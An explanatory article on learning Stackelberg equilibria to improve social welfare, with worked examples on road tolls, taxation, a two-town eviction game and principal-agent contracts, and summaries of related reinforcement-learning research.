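# Learning Stackelberg equilibria to raise social welfare in changing and uncertain multi-agent environments

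## What is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and how can one serve social welfare?

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It applies when one party, the leader, commits to a policy first and one or more followers then adapt to it in their own interest. The leader might be a government that sets income tax, with taxpayers as the followers, or a city that charges cars to enter its centre, with drivers as the followers. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the policy that best serves its goal, given how the followers would respond to each available policy, and the followers respond as expected.

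The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 with a market of two firms, one of which fixes its output before the other chooses. The first firm earns more than it would if both chose at once because it cannot change its output later, even though it would like to cut it once its rival has chosen.

Computer scientists have since used the concept to design public rules. A program acts as the leader and proposes taxes or tolls, simulated or real agents adapt as followers, and the program learns from the result. The leader usually lacks information about the followers, and its environment may change while it learns. The basic problem is easier to understand without either complication.

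### Commitment and best response

Commitment means a binding choice of policy, which the leader does not revise after the followers adapt. A small invented game shows the value of commitment. A government sets a low or high tax on savings, and a citizen either saves or spends. Each cell gives the government's payoff first and the citizen's second.

| | Citizen saves | Citizen spends |
|---|---|---|
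| Low tax | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| High tax | 4, −1 | 2, 0 |

The government collects more with the high tax whatever the citizen does. If the two choose simultaneously, the citizen foresees the high tax and spends, and the government gets 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own policy while the others' policies stay fixed. If the government first binds itself to the low tax, the citizen saves and the government gets 3. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because a government free to reconsider would raise the tax once the citizen had saved.

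*Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) defines the equilibrium formally for one leader and one follower. The leader plays an action *a*, and the follower sees it and plays *b*. A best response to *a* is any *b* that maximises the follower's average payoff. The leader's value for *a* is the payoff it receives when the follower plays a best response, and the Stackelberg choice is the *a* with the highest value. Bai and colleagues call this choice the "best response to the best response".

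When the follower has several best responses, the definition needs a rule for breaking ties. For example, a worker might earn 100 and be willing to work if she takes home at least 60. A tax of 40 leaves her indifferent between working and not working. Under the optimistic convention, the leader assumes that she breaks the tie in its favour, so it expects to collect 40. Under the pessimistic convention, it assumes that she won't work, so it expects nothing from that tax and does better with a tax of 39. Bai and colleagues adopt the pessimistic convention because it gives the leader a worst-case guarantee.

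With many followers, each one's best response depends on the other followers' actions as well as the leader's. The usual definition, also used in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025), treats the leader's policy as creating a game among the followers and takes their response to be a Nash equilibrium of that game. Such a game can have several equilibria. The 2025 paper makes an assumption strong enough to leave only one, while *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the followers have several optimal strategies. In *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026) point out that the optimistic and pessimistic conventions are of little help to a leader who learns by trying policies on live followers. The leader's observations, and therefore its next policy, depend on which equilibrium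 the followers actually reach.

### The nested problem

If the leader's goal is social welfare, finding a Stackelberg equilibrium amounts to solving one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise W(rule, response) over all rules,
subject to the response being optimal for the followers under that rule.

Here W is a number that measures how well society does. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, in which the leader solves the outer problem and the followers solve the inner one. The inner problem makes it hard because the leader cannot judge even one candidate rule without working out or observing how people behave under it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) treats optimal taxation this way, looking for the tax rates that maximise social welfare given that every agent maximises its own utility under those rates. Past data are a poor substitute for solving the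 inner problem, because incomes recorded under an old tax reflect how people responded to that tax, and they may respond differently to a new one. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

### A toll on one of two roads

In a standard example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, drivers travel between the same two points, and there are so many of them that no single car noticeably affects travel times. Road A always takes 1 hour. Road B takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

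Without a toll, everyone takes B. B is faster as long as anyone remains on A, so drivers keep switching until x = 1 and the average time is 1 hour. A planner who could assign routes would do better by splitting drivers evenly. The share x of drivers on B spend x hours each and the rest spend 1 hour each, so the average is x² + (1 − x), which reaches its minimum of 0.75 hours at x = 0.5. Drivers will not keep to that split by themselves, because A takes an hour and B takes half an hour.

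Now the leader charges a toll t on road B, measured in hours of travel that a driver would give up to avoid paying it, with t between 0 and 1. Drivers move to B until its time plus the toll equals the time on A, that is, until x + t = 1. The followers' response is therefore x = 1 − t. Putting this into the formula for the average time gives

(1 − t)² + t = 1 − t + t²,

which is smallest at t = 0.5. That toll yields the even split and the average of 0.75. It is the Stackelberg equilibrium of a leader who wants to minimise travel time, and here it attains the best outcome that any planner could reach.

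The welfare gap is the difference between the best attainable welfare and the welfare that results once followers have adapted. In this example, a toll of t leaves a gap of (t − 0.5)² hours per driver. The gap is 0.25 with no toll, but only 0.01 with a toll of 0.4, which is a fifth below the optimum of 0.5. The toll affects travel times only by changing how drivers split between the roads, so a leader who ignored their response would find every toll equally good.

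One extra car on road B delays all the cars already there, and its driver ignores that delay. Pigou proposed charging drivers for it. The toll on each road should equal the traffic multiplied by the rate at which travel time rises with traffic, both taken at the best split. On road B, that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) restates the classical theorem that such tolls make the fastest overall routing an equilibrium in any network whose travel times vary smoothly with traffic. The theorem assumes that the leader knows those travel times and that all drivers trade time for money at the same rate. A leader who does not know how strongly drivers react to a toll has to learn it.

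The calculation left the toll payments out of the average. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) also leaves them out, for the standard reason that they are "transfers between users and the planner". Someone can still spend the money, so it is not a loss to society. But the drivers are no better off until they get it back. Drivers on A spend 1 hour, while drivers on B spend half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour. Half of the drivers pay 0.5 each, which raises 0.25 per driver, so an equal refund to everyone lowers each driver's burden to 0.75. The refund must not depend on the road a driver took, or it would undo the toll. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) uses refunds that add up to the revenue and do not depend on the driver's path.

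When toll revenue can't be refunded, Pigou's tolls may not be the best ones. Cole and colleagues prove that if travel times are linear in traffic and the money is lost to the drivers, Pigou's tolls never lower the drivers' total burden of travel time plus tolls. They give an example with two symmetric routes joined by a shortcut that takes no time. Without tolls, everyone takes the shortcut and each trip takes 2 units of time. Pigou's tolls cut the travel time to 1.5, but each driver also pays 0.5, so the total is still 2. A toll of 0.5 on the shortcut alone produces the same traffic as Pigou's tolls, and nobody pays it because nobody uses the shortcut. Tolls can therefore be treated as transfers only if the money comes back in some form.

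The two-road example also makes tolls look more useful than they are on many real networks. Researchers measure the inefficiency of selfish routing by the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total. In the example it is 1/0.75, or 4/3, the highest value possible with linear travel times. Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, found ratios between 1.014 and 1.094 on eight real road networks at normal demand, and at most 1.20 when they shifted the demand. A perfect toll would save drivers on those networks between 1 and 17 per cent of their travel time, compared with 25 per cent in the example.

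Paul and colleagues are mainly concerned with another weakness, which is that a toll set for one level of demand can stop working at another. In the two-road example, the right toll doesn't depend on the number of drivers, but it does depend on the time road A takes. If roadworks slow A to 1.5 hours, the best split puts three quarters of the drivers on B, for an average of about 0.94 hours. The old toll of 0.5 leaves them all on B, with an average of 1 hour, the same as with no toll. One remedy is to announce a formula instead of a fixed toll. Suppose each driver on B pays a toll equal to x, the share of drivers on B. Drivers then choose B until their travel time plus toll, 2x, equals the time on A, which gives the right split both before and during the roadworks. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) calls this a reverse Stackelberg game, meaning that the leader commits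 to a policy that depends on the followers' response. A leader whose rules also change the future state of the world has a harder problem, which requires a theory of games with states.

### What the leader maximises

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader maximises its own objective. The definition does not require that objective to be social welfare, but the equilibrium serves society only if it is.

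The two-road example hides this, because a leader who wanted only revenue would collect t(1 − t) per head and would also choose t = 0.5. The two goals lead to the same toll because road A's travel time is fixed. Every driver bears a total of 1 hour in time and toll, so the amount the leader collects equals the time that drivers save. If the roads are instead identical, each taking as many hours as the share of drivers on it, the two goals require different tolls. Without a toll, the drivers split evenly and the average journey takes 0.5 hours, which is the optimum. A leader who tolls one road for revenue and solves its nested problem perfectly chooses t = 0.5. This toll pushes three quarters of the drivers onto the other road and raises the average journey to 0.625 hours, an increase of 25 per cent.

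This matters more in some cases than in others. London has charged for road use since 2003, Stockholm since 2007 and New York since January 2025. New York explicitly aims to raise revenue, which it spends on public transport. Jalota and colleagues modelled the New York zone and the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and found that a flat toll chosen purely for revenue raises the total cost of travel by at most 8 to 25 per cent above the minimum in realistic conditions, and by less than 1 per cent in conditions that match the tolls now in force. Commuters in their model can switch to public transport at a fixed cost, much like road A, which is probably part of why a toll chosen for revenue keeps the total cost of travel so close to the minimum.

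A leader who aims at welfare must define it. A social welfare function turns everyone's outcomes into the single number W. Three forms recur in this literature, and Zheng and colleagues define two of them for their tax experiments.

The plain sum adds up everybody's utility, a number for how well off each person is. Who gets what affects the sum only to the extent that an extra coin adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's. Zheng and colleagues model utility this way, with each additional coin worth less than the last and the effort of work subtracted.

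A sum weighted toward the poor multiplies each person's utility by a weight before adding. Zheng and colleagues make each weight inversely proportional to the person's income and scale the weights to add up to 1. The utility of someone with a third of another person's income then counts three times as much.

Equality times productivity combines two measures of the whole economy. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of people and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The Gini index is the average income difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. Equality is 1 when all incomes are the same and 0 when one person has everything.

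The three can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose three tax schedules would leave a two-person economy with the invented incomes below, and utility equals income.

| Redistribution | Incomes | Plain sum | Weighted sum | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 and 10 | 100 | 18 | 20 |
| Moderate | 60 and 20 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Heavy | 24 and 24 | 48 | 24 | 48 |

In the middle row the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so the weighted sum is 15 + 15 = 30. The Gini index is 0.25 and equality is 0.5, so equality times productivity is 0.5 × 80 = 40. For two people, this last measure always equals twice the poorer person's income, so it doesn't change when only the richer person gains. A different schedule scores highest on each of the three welfare functions. An algorithm can maximise any of them, so someone has to choose which one to use. Zheng and colleagues found the same kind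 of disagreement in their simulated economies, where a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez always beat a simplified US federal schedule on the weighted sum but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

### How leaders and followers learn

The road example needed no learning because a formula, x = 1 − t, gave the response. An economy with trade, savings and tax avoidance has no such formula, so researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a good policy by trial and error. At each step the program partly observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The state then changes, depending on the action and on chance. The policy gives the probability of each action after each observation, and the aim is to find one with the highest average total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy.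 Zheng and colleagues use this method to train both the workers and the tax planner in a simulated economy. Each worker's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's reward is the change in social welfare. The planner can observe prices, trades and what each worker owns, but not how skilled each worker is.

A policy gradient is the most common recipe for improving such a policy. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the network and π(a | o; θ) for the probability of action a after observation o. The program plays a batch of episodes and then moves θ a small step in the direction

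average of [ reward that followed the action × gradient of log π(a | o; θ) ].

The gradient is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely, so actions that led to high rewards become more frequent. The program needs a lot of experience but no equations for the economy. In a Stackelberg problem, this experience becomes outdated when the planner changes the tax. Work that used to pay may no longer do so, so the workers have to learn again, and the planner judges the tax by what they do while they are still learning.

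Some results assume less about the agents than a best response. They assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. For example, suppose a driver chooses between two roads every morning for T days. Her regret is the total time she spent driving minus the time she would have spent if she had always taken whichever road was better over the whole period. She is a no-regret learner if her regret divided by T shrinks toward zero, whatever the other drivers do. She can achieve this without forecasting traffic, by choosing each road with a probability that falls as its accumulated delay grows. Worst-case bounds on the price of anarchy still hold for a crowd of such drivers. Leaders can learn by the same methods, but regret is a less reliable measure for them because it takes the drivers' past behaviour as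 given, and the drivers would have behaved differently under a different toll.

A thousand drivers choosing between two roads can arrange themselves in 2 to the power of 1,000 ways, far too many for a leader to consider one at a time. A mean-field approximation replaces a large crowd of similar followers with the distribution of their states and actions. The road example already used one, since it tracked the share x and not which drivers were on which road. The approximation introduces a small error because it ignores each individual's effect on the others. With a thousand drivers, one who switches to B adds a thousandth of an hour to everyone's journey there, which the approximation treats as zero. The error shrinks as the crowd grows, provided that the followers are alike enough for a distribution to describe them.

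## What changes when the leader's rules govern a world that evolves over time?

The toll on road B affected only one morning's traffic, but most public rules have lasting effects. A tax on savings changes how much capital people own next year, and a fishing quota changes how many fish are left. A leader then has to judge a rule by its later effects as well as its immediate ones, and a follower who looks ahead does the same.

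Game theorists model such a world as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The world is in one of several states. At each step the leader and the follower each take an action, and each receives a reward that depends on the state and on both actions. Chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the same three things. Both players see the state (a leader who sees only part of it has a harder problem). A stationary policy depends only on the current state and ignores the date and the history. If both players use stationary policies, the leader's value from state s is

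V(s) = average of [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] when the game starts in s,

where rₜ is the leader's reward at step t. The discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The follower's value has the same form, with its own rewards and its own discount.

Once the leader fixes a stationary policy, the follower faces a single-agent decision problem. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has a policy that is optimal from every state. In *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, Kudo and Akimoto (2024) apply the same requirement to the leader when they define a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium. A single policy must give the leader the highest attainable value from every starting state, given that the follower best-responds to it, but such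 a policy does not always exist.

### A game in which no policy is best

Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, showed by counterexample that the equilibrium does not always exist. Jean-Marie, a member of that team, later presented a two-state example in a seminar talk, and Kudo and Akimoto work through it. The story below is invented, but it uses the game from that example.

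A regional authority governs two towns, and a firm operates in one of them. Each year the authority either lets the firm operate where it is or evicts it to the other town. The authority wants the firm to stay put, but the firm earns a bonus whenever it moves by choice.

| Authority | Firm | Authority's reward | Firm's reward | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Stays | 1 | 0 | Same town |
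| Permits | Moves | 0 | 1 | Other town |
| Evicts | No choice | 0 | −2 | Other town |

Both players have a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the authority commits to permitting the firm in town 1 and evicting it from town 2. A firm that stays in town 1 for good gets 0. If it moves, it gains 1 now but loses 2 when it is evicted a year later, a loss equivalent to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today. Moving is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the firm stays. The authority then earns 1 every year, for a total discounted value of 10. If the firm starts in town 2, the authority has to evict it first and earns nothing that year, so the authority's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

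The reverse policy, with eviction in town 1, is worth 9 from town 1 and 10 from town 2. To get 10 from both, the authority would need the firm to be willing to stay in either town. The firm gives up a bonus of 1 by staying in town 1, so it stays only if being in town 1 next year is worth at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, more to it than being in town 2. It stays in town 2 only if being there next year is worth at least that much more than being in town 1. These conditions can't both hold, so no stationary policy, even a randomised one, is best from both towns. The threat of eviction in one town keeps the firm in the other, so if the authority permits the firm everywhere, the firm moves every year and the authority gets nothing.

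This matters less if the leader knows where the game will start, because it can then choose the policy that suits that state. The problem also depends on a conflict of interest between the authority and the firm. If the authority valued the firm's rewards as much as its own, permitting the firm everywhere would produce a total of 1 every year from either town, and no policy could do better. But an authority that serves many firms with opposed interests can't share all of their goals, so caring about welfare doesn't remove the problem in general. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) proves that an equilibrium does exist under further assumptions.

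### Why solving one state at a time can fail

Dynamic programming is the standard method for solving an ordinary decision problem. It keeps an estimate of each state's value. At each state, it finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state, then records that sum as the state's new estimate. Repeating this leads to the best policy.

The natural extension to a leader and a follower keeps one estimate per player for each state. At each state, it solves a one-step Stackelberg game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the discounted estimates. Bucarey and colleagues studied such updates, and Kudo and Akimoto show how they can fail.

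The two-town game illustrates the problem. All estimates start at 0. In either town, the firm compares 0 for staying with 1 for moving, so it moves. The authority gets 0 whether it permits or evicts, and we assume it permits when indifferent. The firm's estimates rise to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approach 10 in both towns. The authority's estimates stay at 0 forever, although policies worth 9 or 10 are available. To find the value of evicting in town 2, the method would have to account for the fact that the firm would then stay in town 1. But it holds the firm's expected value for each town fixed when it evaluates an action in town 2.

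Kudo and Akimoto prove the general version. If the updates reach a fixed point, where they no longer change anything, the follower's policy is a best response to the leader's. But the leader's policy is optimal only against an imaginary follower who judges every possible leader policy by the same estimates of the future. A real follower would revise those estimates if the leader changed its policy. The leader can therefore do much worse at the fixed point than it could with its best policy. The updates may also never reach a fixed point. Kudo and Akimoto report that Jean-Marie and colleagues observed this in the same game.

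The failure gets worse if evicting the firm lowers the authority's payoff by 0.01. Permitting the firm in town 1 and evicting it from town 2 is still worth 10 starting from town 1 and 8.99 starting from town 2. But if the firm is in town 2, it will move back by itself the following year, so the authority gets 0.01 more by permitting it. Dynamic programming therefore selects permitting in town 2, which removes the threat of eviction. The only remaining fixed point is to permit the firm everywhere, which is worth 0. In effect, the method lets the leader reconsider in every state, which commitment was meant to prevent.

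### Improving the whole policy

Kudo and Akimoto's remedy is to evaluate each new leader policy as a whole. Take an old policy with value V_old and a candidate f. For each state, compute

Q(s) = leader's reward in s under f + γ × average of V_old(next state),

where the follower already best-responds to all of f, including what f prescribes in other states. Their policy improvement theorem says that if Q(s) is at least V_old(s) in every state, then the value of f is at least Q(s), and so at least V_old(s), in every state.

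In the original two-town game, suppose the old policy permits the firm in both towns and has a value of 0 in each. The candidate policy evicts the firm from town 2. The firm's best response to the candidate is to stay in town 1, so Q is 1 in town 1 and 0 in town 2. Neither is below the old value, so by the theorem the candidate is no worse in either town. Its actual values are 10 in town 1 and 9 in town 2. Switching from the candidate to the reverse policy fails the test, because Q in town 1 would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 10.

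The algorithm repeats this step, so the leader's value never falls in any state. Since there may be no policy that is best from every state, Kudo and Akimoto aim for a Pareto-optimal one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy, and no limit of other policies, does at least as well from every state and better from some state. Both eviction policies meet this definition. If a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium exists, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the equilibrium policies. If not, someone has to decide how much weight to give each starting state, which is much like choosing a social welfare function.

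Kudo and Akimoto prove that the algorithm converges, but they prove that it reaches a Pareto-optimal policy only for a leader whose discount is 0, meaning that it considers only the current step. That is an odd assumption for a government. For other leaders, they prove that no alternative policy could raise the leader's value in every state by nearly the same amount. With a discount of 0.9, this doesn't rule out a policy that would add 10 to the leader's value in one state and 9 in all the others.

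The method also assumes that the leader knows how the environment works and can compute the follower's best response to any policy. Each step searches over whole policies, because choosing the best action separately in each state could break the theorem's condition. Kudo and Akimoto list updates that need less computation and learning from samples as future work.

### Followers who ignore the future

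Dynamic programming does work if the followers are myopic, maximising only their immediate reward. A myopic follower's response in one state depends only on what the leader does in that state, so using fixed estimates of the future doesn't distort the response. Jean-Marie reports that for myopic followers the equilibrium exists and is the fixed point of the updates. The same holds for team games, in which the players share a goal.

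Myopic followers make the leader's problem easier, but they can leave the leader worse off. In the two-town game, a myopic firm takes the bonus of 1 every year, whatever the authority threatens to do later. Every policy is then worth 0 to the authority, so all of them are equilibria.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, assume the followers are myopic to obtain a learning guarantee. In each state, several followers play a one-shot game among themselves and reach a Nash equilibrium. The leader knows everyone's reward function but has to learn how actions change the state. After each episode, it estimates its long-run values by regression on past data and adds an exploration bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It then solves the one-step game in each state.

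The guarantee bounds the leader's regret, the total value it loses over K episodes by not playing the equilibrium from the start. If each episode has H steps and d numbers describe each combination of state and actions, regret grows no faster than H²√(d³K), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Zhong and colleagues prove a similar rate for a leader that learns only from existing data, provided the data cover the situations the equilibrium leads to. This leader subtracts a penalty where data are scarce instead of adding a bonus.

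Their example of myopic followers is a group of new firms in a market dominated by an established one. The new firms aren't sure that the established firm will survive, so they may care only about immediate profit. The assumption suits taxpayers less well, since people who save or train for a better job give something up now for a later return.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, do without myopia. They analyse a version of the state-by-state updates that estimates a value for each combination of state and actions, and they bound the error in the leader's estimates after k rounds by

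6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second remains. ε limits how much either player could lose if the other switched actions, so the bound is informative when ε is small. Jeong and Lee describe this result as the first finite-time guarantee for such updates in general-sum Markov games.

They also show that a suitable ε always exists, but the value they give, 2/(1 − γ), is too large to be useful. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.8, the true values lie between −5 and 5, while the bound's second term is 150. In their numerical test, the measured error shrank geometrically and stayed below the bound. But ε must be at least 0.5 at that game's equilibrium, so the bound can't fall below 7.5, while the leader's true values there are between 2.2 and 2.9. The test game has only one state, so it could not include a threat in one state that affects behaviour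 in another. The bound also measures distance from a fixed point, which in the two-town game can be a policy worth nothing.

### Commitments the leader would rather break

When eviction is costly, the authority gains by announcing that it will evict the firm from town 2, but it would prefer not to if the firm went there. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan at the start, but the leader would want to change it later. The low tax on savings was another example. If followers foresee the change of mind, they won't believe the announcement.

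One response is to punish the leader for breaking its commitment. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) gives this role to an outside party in a market game that two firms repeat many times. The paper derives a condition under which the leader gains no more in total by defecting than by keeping its commitment. Courts and constitutions might play the same role for a government.

The other response is to use only rules that the leader would still want to apply when the time comes. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the leader's policy must be the best one from each state onwards, including states the players never expect to reach. This excludes threats the leader would not want to carry out.

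*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) works through a small example. A leader employs a follower for two rounds and sees only whether each round succeeds. Effort costs the follower 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Each success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the leader. The cheapest contract that makes effort worthwhile pays 1 for a success, because the extra 0.8 chance of that payment just covers the cost of effort. Each round, the leader keeps 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 and the follower keeps 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Over two rounds, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0.2.

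Suppose the leader instead commits to paying nothing in round two if round one fails. Success in round one then also preserves the follower's 0.1 from round two, so a payment of 0.9 is enough. Ivanov and colleagues put the leader's new total at 1.04. (Including lucky successes in an unpaid second round makes it about 1.06.) The threat isn't credible, because after a failure the leader would earn more by offering the usual contract. Carrying it out can also harm a follower who made the effort, since one round in ten fails anyway.

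Giving up the threat lowers the leader's payoff by about 5 per cent, but it raises the follower's total from 0.1 to 0.2, so the joint payoff rises from about 1.16 to 1.2. A leader who wanted to maximise the joint payoff would not make the threat in this example.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, keep full commitment and let the leader's contracts depend on the history. They prove that this can earn the leader strictly more than any policy based only on the current state and date, because such a policy must treat a follower who reached a state by the intended route the same as one who deviated. Finding even a nearly optimal policy that ignores the history is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Surprisingly, it is easier to find a nearly optimal policy that uses the history.

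The leader needs to remember only one number, the total payoff it currently promises the follower from now on. Adding this promise to the state makes dynamic programming work again. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) applies the same idea to games about when to stop, using a recursion for the leader's best value when the follower must receive exactly the promised payoff.

The authority can also solve the two-town game with promises. It promises the firm a payoff of 0 wherever the firm starts and permits it to stay there. If the firm moves, the promise drops to −2, which the authority keeps by evicting the firm once and then restoring the promise of 0. Moving is still worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the firm stays, and the authority gets 10 whichever town the firm starts in. No stationary policy can do this, because it would have to treat the same town in two different ways.

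Bollini and colleagues' algorithm rounds promises to a grid, so the follower might gain a small amount, ε, by disobeying. To correct this, the leader reduces each payment by a fraction √ε and adds the same fraction of the leader's own reward. This gives the follower a stake in the leader's success, and the leader loses at most (H + 1)√ε over H steps.

### Learning credible contracts

Ivanov and colleagues choose subgame perfection because it requires less commitment and penalizes mistakes less, which is useful when both players are still learning. Their algorithm finds the follower's best response to the current contracts, including how the follower would react to any other contract offered in each state. It then finds the leader's best contracts against that response, and repeats both calculations each round. If the game lasts T steps, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium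 in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round gets the contracts in the final states right, since nothing comes after them, and each later round does the same for the states one step earlier.

In a game without an end, the algorithm has no final states to start from and can repeat the same steps indefinitely. In one example, the leader earns 1.5 each time the world changes state, and the follower must make an effort to change it. The leader first offers 1.25 for leaving state 1, which would be enough if the follower ignored later payments. But the follower can stay in state 1 without effort and occasionally collect the 1.25 by luck, so it now wants 1.65 to leave. That is more than the 1.5 the leader earns from the change, so the leader withdraws the offer and returns to where it began.

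If the leader can see the follower's actions, both difficulties disappear. The leader pays exactly what the follower loses by obeying, so the follower never has a surplus that the leader could threaten to take away. The subgame-perfect and Stackelberg solutions are then the same, and one round is enough to find that solution if the leader starts from zero payments.

For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues replace the exact calculations with deep Q-learning, in which neural networks estimate the long-run value of each action. They first tested this method on randomly generated decision trees with a follower who best-responds exactly. The leader's payoff came within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum, although the leader recommended the optimal action in only about 90 per cent of states. The errors were probably in states that the players rarely reach or that matter little.

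Their main experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Total welfare is highest if each player leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish players take coins of both colours. The leader can offer contracts that pay either player according to what both do. Its objective is total welfare minus payments, with welfare weighted ten times as heavily as payments. To make the contracts robust, the leader looks for payments that make the recommended action best for each player whatever the other does.

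After training the leader, Ivanov and colleagues held its policy fixed and trained new players from scratch. Welfare came close to that of fully cooperative players, and the leader paid out just over 30 per cent of the welfare achieved. The new players followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. A simpler scheme that paid out the same share of welfare, but without targeting the payments, achieved much less because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the learned contracts needed small extra payments to work well.

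The welfare gap in the Coin Game is therefore close to zero if one counts only coins. But the money for the contracts comes from outside the game, and the welfare measure doesn't include the cost of raising it. A toll, by contrast, brings in revenue that the leader can return to drivers.

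## Does letting leader and followers take turns at learning find the equilibrium?

A leader who doesn't know what its followers want can still learn by taking turns with them. The followers learn to respond to the current rules, the leader learns the best rules for the behaviour it now sees, and they repeat this until nothing changes. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) develops this idea into a general framework, tries it on electricity tariffs, and proves that the process converges under certain conditions. However, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, which can be much worse for the leader than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

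### How the turns work

The framework starts with one leader and one follower in a Markov game. Each has its own state, a finite set of actions and a stationary policy. The leader begins with any policy, and each round then has two turns:

1. The leader's policy stays fixed while the follower learns a best response to it. The follower treats the leader as part of the environment, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
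2. The follower's new policy stays fixed while the leader learns a best response to it in the same way.

The rounds stop when the leader's policy no longer changes. Neither player needs to know the other's rewards, because each learns from how the other behaves.

To prove convergence, He and colleagues assume that each player always has exactly one best response and that this response changes smoothly. They measure the distance between two policies by adding up the differences in the probability of each action. If the leader's policy changes by some distance, the follower's best response changes by at most d_F times that distance. The constant d_L limits the leader's reaction to the follower in the same way. Mathematicians call d_F and d_L Lipschitz constants, and the process converges if

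d_L × d_F < 1.

For example, suppose d_F is 0.8 and d_L is 0.5, and two copies of the game start with leader policies a distance of 1 apart. After the followers' turn, the follower policies are at most 0.8 apart. After the leaders' turn, the leader policies are at most 0.4 apart, and after another round at most 0.16. Every starting point therefore leads to the same pair of policies, which stays fixed once the players reach it.

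### Smoothing the best responses

Exact best responses tend to jump. A driver who finds road B slightly cheaper takes it every day, and a slightly higher toll makes her switch completely. He and colleagues smooth out such jumps with a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability that rises with its long-run value Q:

probability of a = exp(αQ(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(αQ(b)).

A larger α brings this closer to always choosing the best action. With α = 46, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is about a hundredth as likely to be chosen.

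The algorithm also rounds each policy to the nearest one on a finite list, chosen so that every possible policy is within a distance ε of some policy on the list. With finitely many policies to respond to, the gap in value between the best action and the next best has a smallest size, φ. Setting α = log(1/ε)/φ makes an action that is worse by φ exactly ε times as likely as the best one. After enough rounds, the leader's policy is then within

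[ (1 + d_L + 2A_L + 2d_L A_F) / (1 − d_L d_F) + 1 ] × ε

of the fixed point, where A_L and A_F are the numbers of actions. The rounding and the softmax add a small error at every turn, but each round shrinks the errors from earlier rounds by a factor of d_L d_F, so the total stays limited. If both constants are 0.5, each player has five actions and ε is 0.01, four rounds bring the leader within 0.23 of the fixed point. The largest possible distance between two policies is 2.

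This bound still assumes that the exact best responses change smoothly, which is rarely true when there are finitely many actions. A player with only one best response must choose a single action in each state, because mixing two actions is optimal only if each is optimal by itself. As the other player's policy gradually changes, that action can change only by jumping to a different one, so a smooth response must always stay the same. The assumption therefore holds only in games where each player has one policy that is best whatever the other does.

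He and colleagues acknowledge that requiring smoothness "can be too restrictive", and they offer entropy regularisation as an alternative. They add a bonus to each player's reward for choosing unpredictably,

− sum over actions a of π(a) log π(a),

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best response then mixes actions, is unique and changes smoothly. But smoothness alone doesn't make the process converge, because the product of the two constants must still be below 1. He and colleagues' formula puts each constant at no less than

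(d_r/ρ) × 1/(1 − γ),

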